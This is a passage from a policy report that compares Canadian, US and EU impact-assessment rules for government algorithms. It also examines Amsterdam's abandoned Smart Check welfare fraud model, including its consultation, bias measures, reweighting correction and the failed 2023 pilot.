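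The agency sends the results to the national *market surveillance authority*, the regulator that enforces the Act, using a standard template, but does not have to wait for approval. Public authorities must also register their high-risk systems in an EU database and include a summary of the assessment's findings. Entries on policing, migration and asylum go into a section that the public cannot see. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can demand documents when they need them for their work.

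The agency does not have to consult claimants, although the Act's non-binding preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate, particularly in the public sector. An agency may also rely on an earlier assessment in a similar case, or on one by the supplier. This avoids repetition, but if fifty towns adopted one company's assessment, it could overlook people in some of them. A town where many tenants have irregular incomes, for example, would need to check whether the supplier had considered them.

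The 2026 amendments postponed the duties to choose and support human overseers until 2 December 2027. Article 27 is in the same part of the Act, so its assessment should be postponed too. Until then, a European agency will often have to carry out a *data protection impact assessment* under the GDPR, which is mandatory when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. The Article 27 assessment will supplement this one, and the agency can reuse the parts that overlap.

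The Act does little to penalise organisations that fail to do the assessment. It sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of certain provisions, including the duties in Article 26 for organisations that use high-risk systems, but not the assessment duties in Article 27. Member states must set their own penalties for other breaches, and each decides whether and how far to fine public authorities. A benefits agency could therefore be fined for skipping the assessment in one country but not in another.

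### How the three compare

| | Canada | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Software that makes or assists an administrative decision, including many rule-based systems | AI that is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect | AI in a listed high-risk use |
| Consultation | Earns points but is not needed for a lower level | Users and the public, where appropriate | Encouraged in the preamble |
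| Publication | Full questionnaire results, and the peer review or a summary | List of AI uses and summaries of waivers | Summary of findings, with exceptions |
| Independent check before use | One or two experts from level II | A reviewer inside the agency | None required |
| If the agency fails to comply | Internal measures, possibly including loss of funds | It must stop using the system or grant itself a waiver | Penalties set by each country |

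Of the three regimes, Canada's requires assessments for the widest range of systems and publishes the most. It is probably the only one that would have covered Robodebt, because the others apply only to AI. An outside expert might have noticed the flaw in income averaging within a few hours, provided the department described the calculation honestly.

Priya's model, which picks benefit claims for officers to review, shows how the triggers for an assessment differ when a system really is AI. In Canada it would need an assessment because it scores claimants for officers. In the EU it would probably count as high-risk if the agency used it to decide whose benefits to reduce or reclaim. In the United States the agency could argue that the officer's investigation, not the score, is the principal basis for any decision. That argument would leave out the people whom officers investigated and cleared,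 who may have spent weeks finding old payslips solely because of the score.

None of the three regimes gives the people affected a say in whether the agency may use the model. A department can consult claimants and then launch a system they oppose, usually without needing anyone else's approval. Canada's 2023 directive did require the Treasury Board's approval for systems at level IV. But a project with enough mitigation points would need a risk score above 88%, or about 150 of the 169 points, to stay at that level. A system could therefore score close to the maximum in every area and still start without approval from outside its department.

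## Amsterdam's abandoned welfare fraud model

Before Amsterdam tried out a model that picked welfare applications for investigation, it consulted a council representing welfare recipients, a step that EU law encourages but does not require. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop, but it had no veto. The city continued, ran the model on real applications in 2023, and abandoned it that November because it could not be sure that the model did not discriminate.

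Officials began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019, the year the childcare benefits scandal became public. They wanted to prevent incorrect payments and treat applicants fairly, and they followed most of the usual advice on responsible AI. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the model in June 2025, which was republished as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave the journalists several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as probably the first of its kind.

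### How Smart Check worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can refer it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. An investigation may also delay money the applicant badly needs. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, said more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

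Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection, presumably by preventing overpayments they would have had to repay.

The model scored each application using 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided details such as postal codes that can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that adds up a contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 were considered worth investigating.

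Three officials then took part in the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register. One checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third, from a different department, decided whether to pay. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. The city trained them to use the model's results and wrote instructions to counter automation bias.

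These officials had information that the Dutch childcare reviewers lacked, and a wrongly flagged applicant would lose the benefit only if all of them missed the mistake. The arrangement gave people less protection from a needless investigation, because by the time the third official approved the payment, the applicant might already have handed over bank statements and waited weeks for money.

### What the recipients' representatives said

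The city assessed Smart Check's effects on privacy and human rights. It also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

The Participation Council did not. Its members, up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare and work. Officials presented the model to them in the autumn of 2021 and met them twice more. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, records three objections in the council's formal advice:

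- The model treated characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk, which the council considered discriminatory.
- The city would process a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregular applications. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

The council concluded that the experiment affected fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The developers responded by removing age from the model and reducing the number of characteristics it used, but the city rejected the advice to end the experiment, as it was free to do.

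Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may be right, but people who would reject every version of a model are objecting to its purpose, and removing year of birth does not address that objection.

The elected city council had even less influence at this stage. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt the city was informing them rather than asking for their vote.

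Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its AI systems, also opposed the project. He thought it was illegitimate to judge people by data about past behaviour, because he believed that what people will do is fundamentally unpredictable. He warned that even after the results were balanced for migrants as a whole, the model could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. In November 2023 he formally advised the city to stop.

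### Four ways to measure the same bias

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were mistaken. Whether the model looked biased, and against whom, depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

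| Measure | What it shows | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants it flags by mistake | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share it flags among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Share of its flags that are mistaken | 39.6% | 33.3% |

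The model was harsher on people without Dutch nationality by the first three measures, but harsher on Dutch people by the last, because flags against them were more often wrong. An imperfect model cannot satisfy all such measures at once when groups differ in how often their applications need investigating.

The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice was defensible, but it could leave honest people in one group worse off. In these figures, about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40.3% of the others had nothing to investigate. If the model flagged 15% of each group by mistake, it would pass the city's test, but an honest Dutch applicant would have a 28% chance of being flagged (15 ÷ 53) and an honest non-Dutch applicant a 37% chance (15 ÷ 40.3).

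By the city's measure, the original model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also compared the model's mistakes with those of its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite tendencies to the model, and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

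### The correction and the live pilot

To correct the bias by nationality, the developers *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of whose applications needed investigating, and 100 people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whose applications did. The developers could count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83. Among the applications that didn't need investigating, they would count each of the 60 from people with a Western nationality as 0.83 and each of the 40 from people with a non-Western nationality as 1.25. Both groups would then appear to need investigating half the time, so characteristics that merely indicate nationality would do little to help the model predict which applications need investigating.

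On past applications, the correction almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The developers did not try to correct other differences, and the bias against men remained. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and the correction widened that gap.

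The city then ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications in the spring and summer of 2023, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

| | More likely to get a mistaken flag, by nationality | More likely to get a mistaken flag, by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, past applications | Non-Dutch people (by 30%) | Men (by 14%) |
| Corrected model, past applications | Almost no difference | Men |
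| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch people | Women (by 22%) |
| Caseworkers | Dutch people | Women |

The journalists also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. A city spokesperson replied that the city had not considered whether applicants had children in its own bias analysis.

The model also failed at its main task. It flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at identifying applications that needed investigating. The city, however, wrote in its summary that Smart Check appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives. The disagreement may partly come from the difference between the share of flags that are mistaken and the number. Suppose caseworkers would have flagged 100 people, 50 by mistake, and the model flagged 130, 62 by mistake. The share of mistaken flags would fall from 50% to 48%, but 12 more people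 would face a needless investigation.

The comparison with caseworkers is also somewhat uncertain. The article describes staff reviewing the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says in its methodology that the model completely replaced caseworkers' first screening. If so, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier record, and a change in who was applying could explain some of the difference. The city could have avoided this by having caseworkers screen a random half of the applications without seeing the model's results.

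### Why the correction did not last

The developers had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which were unusual because caseworkers had already found something suspicious in each case. More than half had the label "investigation worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose caseworkers investigated people with three registered addresses only when something else was also wrong, such as a missing bank statement. They would find an error in most of those cases, and the model would treat three addresses as a strong warning sign, even though most ordinary applicants with three addresses might simply have moved house twice.

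This can explain why the model flagged too many people, a problem the city could have reduced by raising the 0.56 threshold. It does not explain why the bias changed direction, and nobody seems to have established the cause of that change.

The correction may have suited earlier applicants better than later ones. Reweighting balances groups in the data developers already have. If the model then relies less on addresses and more on earlier benefits, and the next year's Dutch applicants have received benefits more often, it will wrongly flag more of them. The effect on parents shows that a correction for one group can change the results for another.

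The labels were another weak point because, as the city acknowledged, staff had to judge subjectively what was worth investigating. If they were quicker to find fault with one group's paperwork, the model would learn that bias. Their judgement also affected the test, because a flag counted as mistaken only when an official decided there was nothing to investigate.

Chance may also have contributed to the gap between men and women. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, a gap of about 22%. Even if it treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time. The city's evaluation called its bias analysis inconclusive, which is reasonable with numbers this small. A pilot of this size could also have missed a moderate bias.

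The city could have found the reversal before anyone was investigated because of the model. Experts had already checked the original model's flags without any consequences for the people concerned, and the city could have repeated this check with the corrected model on several months of new applications.

### Did the assurance work?

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive member responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The elected council endorsed the decision in April 2024. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

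There is a fairly strong case for calling this a success. Amsterdam looked for bias, corrected what it found, tested the correction in practice and stopped within months when the results were poor. It let outsiders examine its work, though the findings were likely to embarrass it. Australia's health department, by contrast, introduced its aged-care formula without a live trial of the final version.

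No rule required Amsterdam to end the pilot. Groot Wassink told councillors he would have found it hard to justify a model with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. An official under less political pressure could have pointed to the inconclusive analysis and granted the extra year. The decision would have depended less on who held the office if the city had agreed a limit beforehand, such as ending the pilot if any group's share of mistaken flags exceeded another's by a fifth. The city would have needed a larger trial to apply that limit reliably.

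Before the results were in, the city also stated in its Algorithm Register entry that the model can judge which applications need investigating better than staff can, and that it treats almost all groups more equally. The entry now marks Smart Check as out of use, but a version last changed in September 2025 still lists both advantages.

### A question that testing could not answer

De Zwart, a critic of the project, acknowledged that the city had used every responsible-AI tool, but thought it had applied them to "fundamentally a bad idea". Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had opposed the pilot partly because it might discriminate.

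The pilot's results supported the council's concern about discrimination, but the council's objection about proportionality did not depend on them. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, about 48 of the 1,600 in the pilot would have been, and the model processed the data of more than 1,550 other people to help find them. The city could reply that caseworkers already read every application, and that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt. These are good replies, but the disagreement is about what the city may do to its residents to achieve a given benefit, and even perfectly balanced error rates would not settle it.

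In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2025) discusses COMPAS, the American score that predicts reoffending. He argues that even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, people would still have to decide whether the state may detain someone for a crime they have not committed. He also argues that choosing how strongly to correct a disparity is a political decision, even if it looks technical. Amsterdam's choice of the false positive share fits this description, since it determined which applicants would bear the remaining mistakes.

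Amnesty International wants to ban government risk profiling and asks agencies to stop using it now. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports strikingly little evidence that such algorithms are effective. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that has examined systems for government ministries, would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions and without using characteristics such as gender.

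More safeguards may not win over the people affected either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not overcome their basic opposition. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in developing these systems. Amsterdam did involve them, but ran into difficulty when they rejected the project.

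Consultation can test a system's purpose only if rejection is a possible result. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* tell officials to make clear from the start what they will do with people's input, and allow for decisions that go against it. That is reasonable, because fifteen people cannot speak for all of the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, and other residents also have an interest in how the city spends its money. But in the spring of 2022, the city could have given elected councillors the council's advice, with a written answer to each objection, and asked them to vote before it developed the model further. The councillors might have approved the model anyway, but they would have decided whether Amsterdam should profile applicants before officials spent another year trying to do it fairly.

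De Zwart suggested using the same kind of technology to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would still process personal data and make mistakes, but a mistaken flag might lead to an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit.

### Back to the caseworkers

Caseworkers now choose which applications to investigate, as they did before. Bodaar said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. This settles the objection to the model but leaves the problem of discrimination, because the city's own analysis had found that the caseworkers were biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. Van der Vliet said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory.

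The city's spokesperson said Amsterdam had long led the way in trusting people and not penalising them for mistakes, but had reached the limits of what a municipality can do. The spokesperson said national law "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". This is a fair point about penalties, but a city can still examine how its own staff choose whom to investigate.

The elected council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly, according to the municipality's decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. An Advisory Council has since replaced the Participation Council, and its rules bar former Participation Council members from joining (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). New members may bring fresh views, but the people who spent months questioning officials about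 Smart Check cannot use that experience on the new council.

According to a draft letter from Gemeente Amsterdam, councillors have asked how the city prevents bias when staff handle welfare applications and what it does about complaints of discrimination. The city could check for such bias without a model by rechecking a random sample of applications each year. It has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.
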